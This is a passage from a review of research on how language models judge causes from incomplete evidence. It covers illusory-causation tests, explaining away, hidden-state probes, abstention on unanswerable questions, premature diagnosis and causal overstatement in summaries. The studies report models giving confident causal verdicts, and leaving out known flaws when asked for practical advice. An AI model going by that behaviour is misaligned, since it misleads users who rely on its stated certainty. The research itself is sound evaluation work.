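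Reasoning helped one larger model in this benchmark. With written reasoning, Qwen3-235B's answer rate was 43 percentage points higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and without it the gap disappeared. But in Feng and colleagues' medical cases, reasoning made all seven models answer early in at least 94% of cases. The results may differ because the prompts for the invented languages explained how to check whether the clues determined the answer.

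Language models used as graders add their own errors. Kalai and colleagues note that such a grader may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct, which would reward the behaviour being tested. Causal answers are harder to grade because a refusal counts as a Wise Refusal only if it names the right missing fact, and the grader has to recognise whether it does.

Models can also produce faulty answer keys. In the medical cases, three models decided when the evidence became sufficient, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. People checked only some of these labels. Agreement makes careless errors less likely, but models can share a mistake. It is also easier to see when the evidence became sufficient if one already knows the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8 helped set the labels, yet when it took the test, it reached the end of 59.8% of the cases without giving an answer.

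## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Benchmark questions differ in many ways, so a wrong answer rarely shows why the model got it wrong. An experiment that varies one factor and holds the rest fixed can show more about the reason. Psychologists have designed many such experiments to study how people judge causes, and researchers have adapted some for language models.

### A medicine that makes no difference

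Suppose 200 patients have the same illness and half of them take a pill.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists measure the *contingency* between a supposed cause and an outcome as Δp, the probability of the outcome with the cause minus its probability without it. Here Δp is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, people are good at detecting real relationships but tend to rate the cause too highly when the contingency is zero.

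A model that calls this pill effective makes a different mistake from one that blames the games for playground aggression. Several explanations fit the strong correlation in the playground survey equally well, but the pill table contains no correlation. If the pill worked and the two groups were otherwise alike, more of the patients who took it should have recovered. The table is therefore evidence against a link, but not proof, because sicker patients may have been more likely to take the pill, which could hide a benefit. Tian and Pearl's bounds allow any effect between −0.5 and 0.5, and because that range is symmetrical, the table gives no reason to expect a benefit rather than a harm.

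In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) turned this task into 1,000 written scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models to rate the treatment using only a number, from 0 (not effective) through 50 ("quite effective") to 100, and the right rating was always 0.

| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings at exactly 0 |
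|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Some scenarios used real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. A model that rated paracetamol highly might have been drawing on prior knowledge, even though the prompt asked for a judgment based on the records. Other scenarios used invented names, such as the medicine "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn", so the models could have no prior knowledge of them. If familiar names had caused the high ratings, the ratings should have been lower for invented names. Instead, they were if anything slightly higher for invented and unnamed treatments. The prompt itself remains a possible cause, since every version suggested, before showing the records, that the treatment might work.

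The size of the bias is uncertain, partly because of the scale. On a scale that starts at zero, every error pushes the average up. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, found a larger illusion in people given this kind of scale than in people given one that also allowed negative ratings. The models also had no option for "unsure", and some may have answered 50 instead.

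Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the records may also matter. The one list they print has 32 patients. It starts with 13 who took the medicine and recovered, then has six who did not take it, and ends with 13 who took it and did not recover. Their summary gives a recovery rate of 80% in both groups, but the list gives 50%. The contingency is zero either way. A model could answer 50 here because it misread "effective" as the share of treated patients who recovered, without judging that the medicine works.

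The experiment also lacked scenarios in which the treatment worked. People's ratings of causal strength rise and fall with Δp, according to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026). A model that rated useless medicines at 40 and effective ones at 90 would be biased but still using the records, whereas a model that rated both at 75 would be ignoring them. All three models date from 2024, and none could count the patients in writing before answering, so the result is weak evidence about current models that can.

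### When one cause makes another less likely

A woman is sneezing. She may have a cold, an allergy or both. Suppose that each condition affects 20% of people, independently of the other, and makes a person sneeze with probability m = 0.8. Other things, such as dust, make people sneeze with probability b = 0.1. Someone with k of the two conditions then sneezes with probability

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)^k,

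which is 10% for neither, 82% for one and 96.4% for both.

Out of 1,000 people, 40 have both a cold and an allergy, 160 have only a cold, 160 have only an allergy and 640 have neither. About 39, 131, 131 and 64 people in those groups, respectively, sneeze. So 170 of the 365 people who sneeze have a cold, or 47%. Among those who sneeze and have an allergy, the figure is 39 of 170, or 23%. Learning about the allergy roughly halves the probability of a cold, because the allergy already accounts for the sneezing. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. The probability doesn't fall below 20%, the share of all 1,000 people who have a cold, because an allergy does nothing to prevent one. A doctor who ruled out a cold because the patient had an allergy would be overconfident.

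*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) measures explaining away in cases where the effect occurs, as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present. In the example, 67% of people who sneeze without an allergy have a cold, compared with 23% of those who sneeze and have an allergy, so the measure is 0.67 − 0.23 = 0.44. This difference depends heavily on how often unlisted causes produce the effect.

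| Chance that unlisted causes produce sneezing | Cold, if allergy absent | Cold, if allergy present | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 67% | 23% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 31% | 21% | 0.10 |

Dettki and colleagues gave more than 20 models 11 questions of this form, set in stories about the economy, the weather and society, and compared their answers with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment. The stories said that either of two causes could bring about the effect but gave no probabilities. The students scored about 0.1 on explaining away. Most models scored well above that, and many scored higher still when they reasoned step by step.

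The researchers checked a second rule. If nobody knows whether the effect has occurred, learning about one of two independent causes should not change the probability of the other. The students often broke this rule, while most models followed it. In the companion paper *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model that follows it.

The models don't necessarily reason better than the students about explaining away, because the stories give no probabilities and so there is no correct value to compare the answers with. Dettki and colleagues treat the students' weak explaining away as a human bias, but as the last row of the table shows, 0.1 is the right answer for someone who thinks that unlisted causes produce the effect half the time. Their own analysis suggests that the students did think something like this. They fitted the formula above to each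 set of answers, allowing the two causes different strengths, and subtracted b from the average strength. A score of 1 means that the listed causes always produce the effect and nothing else ever does. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1.

A model that assumes the stated causes are the only ones will be too sure of them when it reasons about real events. The playground survey, for example, mentions games and aggression but not bullying. The assumption is reasonable in a puzzle that states two causes, though, and Dettki and colleagues point out that their prompts never said whether to consider others. Stating in half of the prompts that other causes also operate would show whether the models can drop the assumption when they should.

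Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any condition, even when random strings replaced the variable names. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) compared four models with people on the same kind of problem. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, and two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro, showed none.

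### Same evidence, different question

A finding can sound damaging to a study but be irrelevant to the question asked. A model that reacts to the tone of the evidence will then give the wrong verdict. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) tests for this with pairs of prompts that repeat the evidence word for word and change only the causal question.

In one pair, researchers send reminder letters at random to study how smart meters affect electricity use. The letters serve as an instrument, like the irrigation subsidy described earlier, so they must affect electricity use only through the meters. But households that can't install a meter also use less electricity after getting a letter, because the letters contain tips on saving energy. The correct label for this finding is "Challenges" if the question is whether the letters also affect electricity use through the tips, but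 "Wrong Target" if the question is whether they work by prompting landlords to renovate, which the finding doesn't address. Other pairs use favorable evidence, such as similar earlier trends in sixth-grade mathematics, which support a comparison of sixth-grade results but not of ninth-grade ones.

There are 49 pairs. A pair counts as correct only if both labels are right, so a model that gives the same label twice gets no credit for that pair. Two human reviewers independently labeled 45 of the pairs correctly.

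Kong and Li had the models score the four answer options instead of writing answers. They compared these scores with the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model at a given layer. To read the hidden state, they trained a *linear probe* on 144 separate prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up the numbers with fixed weights. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

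| Source of the label | Pairs right, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Option with the highest score | 4 |
| Classifier trained on the four option scores | 8 |
| Probe trained on the hidden state | 21 |
| Best of three classifiers trained on the text alone | 4 |

Guessing at random among the four labels would get about three pairs right, so the model's preferred options were hardly better than chance. The probe did much better. It also recovered 21 pairs when the researchers tested it on types of evidence missing from its training prompts, so it probably had not just memorised the usual verdict for each type. In the other two models, probes recovered 21 pairs (Qwen3-8B) and 18 pairs (Llama-3.1-8B).

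The first and third rows of the table aren't a fair comparison, because only the probe was trained on the task. The second row gives a fairer comparison, and the gap between 8 and 21 suggests that the hidden state contains relevant information that the option scores lack. Even so, the probe failed on more than half of the pairs. Its score can also depend on technical choices such as the strength of regularisation, which limits how closely a probe fits its training prompts. Changing that setting raised Qwen3-8B's total from 21 to 29.

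The fourth label, "Unresolved", is the most relevant to underdetermined questions. It applies to evidence that addresses the question but doesn't settle it. Kong and Li included the label in the training prompts but not in the 49 pairs. Their result therefore concerns whether a model can tell that evidence is about something else, which is a separate skill from recognising that relevant evidence is inconclusive.

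### Same evidence, different setting

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, kept the statistics fixed and changed the setting of the question. Each of six scenarios described a correlation between a company's use of generative AI and some business outcome, with a flaw such as a missing control group. One version of each scenario asked for academic scrutiny and the other for practical advice. A reply counted as cautious if it withheld a causal judgment and explained why. The four models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of academic replies and in 6.7% to 18.3% of practical ones.

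Of the 240 practical replies, 200 answered prompts that asked for a recommendation or a rationale, and only one of those 200 replies was cautious. Nearly all the caution in the practical setting came from the other 40. The models could evidently identify the flaws, since they did so in the academic setting, but they seldom mentioned them when asked for advice.

However, the experiment changed more than the setting, because the academic prompt also included a request for scrutiny. The academic scores may therefore overstate how cautious the models are without such a request. Recommending the software can also be sensible without proof that it caused the improvement, for instance if a trial costs little. Leaving out the caveat that the cause is unproven is still a failure when the reader will take the recommendation as a claim that the software worked.

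### What a probe finds and what the model says

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger gap between hidden states and replies. Ding and Zhang used 80 items from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, in which the story contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Each item has a twin that asks whether the supposed effect produces the cause. They trained a probe on ordinary items and applied it to these. The probe recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9% of the time in every model, from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to the 72-billion-parameter version, while the models' yes-or-no replies were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. They conclude that the models encode the right answer but revert to common sense when they reply.

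Several of the paper's own figures count against the explanation that models revert to common sense. On these items the right answer always contradicts common sense, so a model that always reverted to it would score close to 0%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% on them, and only 54% on items where the story and common sense agree. Some models answered "yes" almost regardless of the question. DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so every time and scored 47.5%, the share of questions for which "yes" was correct. Under another wording, where the right answer was always "yes", Qwen2.5-7B answered "yes" in only 11% of cases, which is consistent with either a pull towards common sense or a general tendency to answer "no".

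The probe's success is also open to doubt. It was trained to tell each question from its reversed twin, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that this label was partly confounded with the question's format. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the question's direction, even if the model had not worked out the answer. The probe and the replies also seem to have been scored on different sets of prompts. A score such as 99.4% is possible with 160 prompts but not with 80, so the probe's figures must include the reversed twins, while the reply figures cover only the 80 items.

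Ding and Zhang then ran a better-controlled test with six types of story, including direct causes, common causes and mere correlations. Two of the types described the same observed data and differed only in the result of an intervention. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's replies were both right on every story, so there was no gap between them to explain. When they trained a probe without the two matched types and tested it on them, its accuracy on the direct-cause stories fell to 8.3%, while the replies were still all correct. The model's answers on those stories therefore can't have depended on what this probe detected.

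The evidence that the form of the answer matters is stronger. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A", compared with 26.3% when it was simply asked about the cause. The right answer was apparently always the first option. A preference for the first option probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the model chose the first option less than 40% of the time when the researchers offered "yes" and "no" in the same order. But the choice assumes that one of the two directions is right and leaves out a common cause, so it can't show whether the model would detect that the question was open.

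### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract a label from the model's hidden state, but it leaves open whether the label could have come from the wording of the prompt, whether the same formula works for other wordings, and whether the model uses the information when it answers.

Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt helps with the first. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether a model's answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. The paper gives a reason to expect this. A model computes its decision to refuse, so its hidden state must contain that decision, but correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent. Identifiability is an intermediate case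 because it depends on the evidence and the question, which are both in the prompt, so a model could work it out but doesn't have to.

Ding and Zhang tested their probes on the same items phrased in five ways, one of them in Chinese. A probe trained on one phrasing was at least 95% accurate on that phrasing but averaged 67% on the other four, where chance is 50%. The probes were therefore detecting something tied to each phrasing.

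Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect. Ding and Zhang removed the direction that separated questions from their reversed versions, and the difference between the model's responses to the two shrank by 96%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the hidden state along the first direction changed the accuracy of the replies by at most 2.5 percentage points, so that direction plays some part in telling the questions apart but does not control the answer.

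In another trial, they took 42 items that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong and replaced the hidden state with one from a similar item that it had got right. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% when the replacement came from a random item. They made the replacement at the last token in what they describe as the model's last block. After that point, the model only converts the hidden state into a word, so it would give the other item's answer. The 57% may therefore only reflect how often the two items had the same correct answer.

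Even if steering a model along a direction doesn't change its behaviour, the model may still use the information that direction detects. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for detecting a concept, such as truthfulness, with directions for changing the model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for changing behaviour.

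### Probes for unanswerable questions

For someone with an underdetermined question, it would be more useful to know whether a model's hidden state encodes that the evidence leaves the answer open. If it does, the model has this information but doesn't use it when answering; otherwise, the model would have to learn to recognise such questions.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) proposed that models encode whether a question is answerable even when they answer it anyway. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for this encoding by computing a direction, the average difference between hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions, much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. A new question's position along that direction indicates which group it resembles.

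Some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics problems with a missing condition. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such problems to five reasoning models and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes trained on the models' hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models could often explain what was wrong with it, but this is weaker evidence because the question gave the answer away. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models identify missing information early but abstain less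 well than versions of the same models with ordinary instruction training.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied how far such a signal generalises. They trained probes in six open-weight models on three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with missing information, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. The table gives the AUROC for each test, where chance is 0.5.

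| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with missing information | Another set of the same kind | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passages without the answer | Another set of the same kind | 0.77–0.90 |
| Questions nobody can answer | Mathematics with missing information | 0.46–0.57 |

On the mathematics and passage questions, the probes far outperformed a classifier that counted words, so they weren't relying on vocabulary alone. The failure in the last row is harder to interpret because questions nobody can answer differ in style from ordinary ones, and the word counter could identify them almost as well as the probe. After the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that word counts could predict, transfer to mathematics improved in several models.

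The probes did poorly in conversations where a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of conversations, probes trained on single questions classified the user's information as sufficient too early, typically by one or two messages. Probes trained on the conversations did better, but did not outperform counting the user's words.

A direction in a model's hidden state can change how much doubt the model expresses without tracking whether that doubt is justified. In an example from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model correctly said that a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama" was unambiguous. After the researchers added an "ambiguity" direction to its hidden state, the model called the question slightly ambiguous, on the grounds that different people have held the title.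 On causal questions, adding such a direction could produce false abstentions as easily as correct ones.

None of these probes concerns causal questions, and they may not carry over to them. A missing quantity in a mathematics problem stops the calculation, but the playground survey contains every number needed to calculate the difference of 0.6 between players and non-players. It lacks only an account of how the children came to play. A direct test could give a model two versions of the survey that differ in a single clause. In one, the children choose whether to play, and in the other, a coin toss decides. The numbers would be identical, but only the coin-toss version would identify the effect. If a probe could separate such pairs, even for causal graphs and wordings absent from the probe's training data, that would be good evidence that the model represents identifiability. Comparing the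 probe's outputs with the model's replies would then show how often the model claims to know a cause even though it internally represents the evidence as unable to establish it.

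## Explanations written for real data, and what readers do with them

When a phone app explains why a user slept badly on Tuesday, nobody can look up the right answer, and the record of that night may fit a dozen causes. An auditor can still check whether the evidence the model received justifies the confidence of its explanation.

### Unusual days in students' lives

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured epistemic overreach in 14,922 explanations of unusual days. The study used phone records and mood surveys from three groups of American college students: StudentLife (45 students over one term), GLOBEM (237 students over several years) and CollegeExperience (150 students over several years). A day counted as unusual if a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If a student's days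 followed a bell curve, about one in six would meet this threshold, so some of these days may have had no particular cause.

Three models explained 829 such days, with three levels of evidence for each day. The lowest level covered activity, sleep and any mood reports. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the highest added wider context, such as assignment deadlines in StudentLife, or location and the university calendar in the other two groups. The models received two kinds of instruction. The open kind was to say what may have caused the unusual day. The bounded kind added requirements to keep to the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty when support was weak.

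The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano. All three are small or cheap, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest models of late 2026.

### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about it. Three are about causes: whether the explanation names a cause without support, treats an association as a cause, or adds a mechanism that nobody could observe in the data. The others cover missing information (three questions), excessive confidence (three), timing (four), and diagnoses or states of mind (three). The score is the share of questions answered "yes", so lower is better. The table shows roughly how the questions would apply to three invented explanations of a day when a student took few steps.

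| Explanation | Faults | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stress about tomorrow's deadline clearly kept her indoors. | Unsupported cause, association as cause, speculative mechanism, overstated certainty, too little hedging, assumed state of mind | 6/16 = 0.38 |
| She may have been stressed. | Unsupported cause, assumed state of mind | 2/16 = 0.13 |
| She had a deadline the next day, but the records don't show whether that affected her. | None | 0 |

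Under open instructions, the average score was 0.168 in StudentLife, 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience, or two to three faults per explanation. The models hardly ever got the timing of events wrong. They did worst on causes, where the averages were 0.394, 0.295 and 0.325. These are average shares of the three causal questions, so the share of explanations with at least one causal fault could be anywhere from 39% (if faults always came in threes) to 100% in StudentLife, and from 30% to 89% in GLOBEM.

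Two of the paper's co-authors checked the rubric by independently scoring 100 explanations. They agreed on whether an explanation overreached at all in 75% of cases, and their scores correlated strongly (0.817). They gave the same answer to 86.3% of the individual questions, but because most answers are "no", two people who each answered "yes" at random 12% of the time, Claude's average rate, would agree on 79%. The check compared the co-authors only with each other, so it is evidence that people can apply the rubric fairly consistently, but not that Claude applied it correctly.

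The rubric is also strict about speculation. Zhu and colleagues argue that "may suggest stress" can overreach if nothing in the record points to stress. By that standard, a reply that offered stress, illness and a day off as possibilities might lose marks, although listing alternatives is a reasonable response to an open question. Under the open instruction, models were asked what *may* have caused the day, so some of the faults may come from following the instruction. None of the 16 questions penalises a model for saying too little. A model that refused to explain anything would get a perfect score, so the audit can't detect false abstentions.

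### Richer evidence and stricter instructions

More evidence might be expected to reduce speculation, but it did so only for some models.

| Model and dataset | Open, least evidence | Open, fullest evidence | Bounded, least evidence | Bounded, fullest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StudentLife | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.059 | 0.067 |
| Llama, GLOBEM | 0.123 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.025 |
| Llama, CollegeExperience | 0.131 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
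| Qwen, StudentLife | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.139 |
| Qwen, GLOBEM | 0.177 | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| Qwen, CollegeExperience | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5-nano, StudentLife | 0.211 | 0.223 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5-nano, GLOBEM | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-nano, CollegeExperience | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.074 | 0.089 |

GPT-5-nano overreached slightly more with the fullest evidence than with the least, in every dataset and under both instructions. Averaged over the three models, the open score stayed flat in StudentLife and fell in the other two datasets, mostly because of Llama. Llama's score of 0.016 amounts to one fault in every four explanations. Zhu and colleagues consider Llama more conservative, but a three-billion-parameter model might also have scored this low by repeating a long list of readings without explaining anything.

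Zhu and colleagues suggest that models overreach most when the data are rich enough for a plausible story but too weak to establish a cause. For example, a deadline in a student's calendar suggests stress but doesn't show that the student felt any. The scores support this idea only weakly. With the least evidence, the three datasets had almost the same average score (0.164 to 0.170), and adding deadlines in StudentLife didn't raise its average.

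The bounded instructions lowered the average score by about 40%, to 0.098 in StudentLife, 0.083 in GLOBEM and 0.090 in CollegeExperience. GPT-5-nano's score fell by about 60%, but Qwen's fell by only 6% to 18%. In a few conditions where Llama already scored close to zero, its score rose slightly. The instructions reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than overconfident wording.

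Some improvement is unsurprising, because the bounded instructions describe much of what the rubric rewards. Nobody tested whether students would still find the bounded explanations useful.

### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Doctors use the term *premature closure* for committing to a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In one example from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia without requesting any blood tests. It missed the patient's acute leukaemia, even though it had been told in its instructions that the cases concerned blood disorders.

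Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, measured both premature diagnoses and unnecessary refusals. They took 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, had a language model translate them into English, and divided each into up to five sections, beginning with the patient's symptoms on admission. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements. The researchers set aside the hospital's diagnoses, partly because the treating doctors had met the patients and may have known things the notes left out. The labels therefore reflect what the written evidence supports, which is the right standard for judging whether a diagnosis is premature.

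The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even when instructed to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, most of them gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases where the psychiatrists considered the evidence insufficient. Instructions to be careful made premature diagnoses less common, but also made the models withhold a diagnosis in more of the cases that supported one. When the models received a note one section at a time, they often gave a diagnosis before the psychiatrists would have, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than the timely ones. Their responses rarely included a request for more information unless the prompt suggested it.

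GPT-5.4 sorted the replies into diagnoses, requests for information and abstentions. Unlike the sensing audit, this study compared its AI judge with people. Three of the researchers labelled 149 replies with a kappa of 0.89, which fell only to 0.86 when GPT-5.4 was added as a fourth rater. The judgments that notes were insufficient are less reliable. The two psychiatrists agreed that a note was insufficient in only 9% of cases and disagreed in nearly 10%. If the senior psychiatrist ruled most of the disputed notes insufficient, a competent psychiatrist could have been willing to make about half of the diagnoses counted as premature.

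Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from some medical exam questions and gave them to five models, telling the models they could abstain. They also tested the models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, and counted the replies that gave specific guidance when the model should have asked for details, expressed doubt or sent the patient to a doctor. A second run added a safety prompt that encouraged caution.

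| Model | Exam questions without a right option: answered | Same, with safety prompt | HealthBench: inappropriate guidance | Same, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

The safety prompt lowered accuracy on intact exam questions by an average of only one percentage point for four of the models. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones.

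The exam figures don't measure how models handle underdetermined evidence, because a model may pick a listed option when the symptoms point clearly to one disease missing from the list. The HealthBench questions come closer. Models gave inappropriate guidance on 73% to 96% of the questions that lacked important details but contained no signs of danger, compared with 5% to 36% of those that lacked details and seemed urgent. But inappropriate guidance doesn't necessarily mean settling on a single cause. In an example from Handler and colleagues, a patient described hand tremors, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible diagnoses and some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. That reply may have been too long or too specific, but it did not settle on one cause.

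A model can also give a diagnosis despite having low confidence in it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a model's confidence in a diagnosis separately from its decision to answer, ask or abstain.

### Naming the root cause of an outage

Software engineers investigate an outage by looking for its *root cause*. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models reason about such failures, describes the task as "identifying the originating fault behind a system failure". This definition implies a single fault, but an outage may result from two faults that would each have been harmless alone, and the surviving logs may fit several explanations.

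*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests models on reports of cloud incidents and finds that they often invent plausible causes when a report gives little context. In one incident affecting file uploads, the cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The model blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still received a high score because the automatic grading counts words shared with the reference answer, such as "file upload". Many reference answers have the form "A due to B", so a model that describes the symptom A correctly can score well even if it gets the cause B wrong.

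The benchmark has a recorded cause for each incident, so it measures whether an answer is wrong, not whether its certainty is justified. Some of the reports may not have contained enough information to identify the cause. In those cases, a good engineer would ask for the logs, but a score based on shared words would reward a guess.

### Turning a correlation into a cause

Models often make correlational findings sound more causal when someone asks them to simplify a study or explain its practical implications, according to *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an October 2026 article from the Annenberg School for Communication about work at the University of Pennsylvania. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and three colleagues published the underlying paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that August, and the news site Silicon Canals reported its results in detail.

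The researchers used software to classify 194,631 social science papers that relied on a single snapshot of data, with no randomisation. About 46% used causal language in the title or abstract. A model that summarises such a paper may therefore overclaim just by repeating its wording.

To test whether summarisers repeat causal claims or invent them, the researchers took 28 abstracts with causal wording and prepared several versions. One kept the content but described only associations. Another kept the causal wording and added a note that the study could not by itself establish causality. A third added the note and some feedback, labelled as coming from an AI, on the problems of interpretation. GPT-4.1 and people with university degrees both summarised the abstracts.

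| Version of the abstract | Causal summaries by people | Causal summaries by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, with a note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with a note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten to describe associations only | 49.6% | 89.8% |

When abstracts made no causal claim, GPT-4.1 still gave nearly nine in ten of them a causal summary, so it was not merely repeating the scientists' mistakes. An explicit warning helped the model much more than careful wording did, whereas careful wording helped people more. The researchers caution that the two experiments addressed different questions and can't be used to rank people against models.

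A larger comparison added GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When prompted for plain language or real-world significance, all five models made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When they were prompted for caution, the average rate fell to 5.0%. This resembles Okumura's finding that models became much less cautious when asked for practical advice. But every paper in the sample was correlational, so the least causal summary was always the best. Prompting for caution might also remove a justified causal claim from the summary of a randomised trial, and this comparison could not have detected that.

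*Narrative License*, a web page by the same University of Pennsylvania research group, warns that models can also adapt their summaries to a user's attitudes and beliefs.

The experiment's 1,105 participants also answered questions about what they had read. Those who saw the note were less inclined to agree that the study provided causal evidence, but on average they still agreed. None of the three altered versions made a detectable difference to whether participants thought changing one variable would change the other. A disclaimer under a chatbot's explanation might therefore change how people judge the evidence without changing what they expect to happen if they act on it.

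### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also see an AI model's answer. The researchers chose the questions so that this answer would nearly always be wrong. None of the questions was about causes.

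The table gives the share of questions that participants declined. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
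| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, access to the AI raised their average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%. People with access gave fewer right answers in total, so some must have abandoned an answer they would otherwise have got right.

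With money at stake, people consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" less often than they originally had. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure. In the second experiment, participants with AI and money at stake got an average of 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, so they lost roughly 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent without AI.

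Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. This argument holds for the results, but it is less clear that it holds for the participants' reasoning. Someone who has found chatbots usually right about films, and doesn't know that the researchers picked questions to make this one fail, has a reason to trust its answer. Average confidence in the paid condition was 73.5, so most participants in it probably thought that answering was a good bet. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

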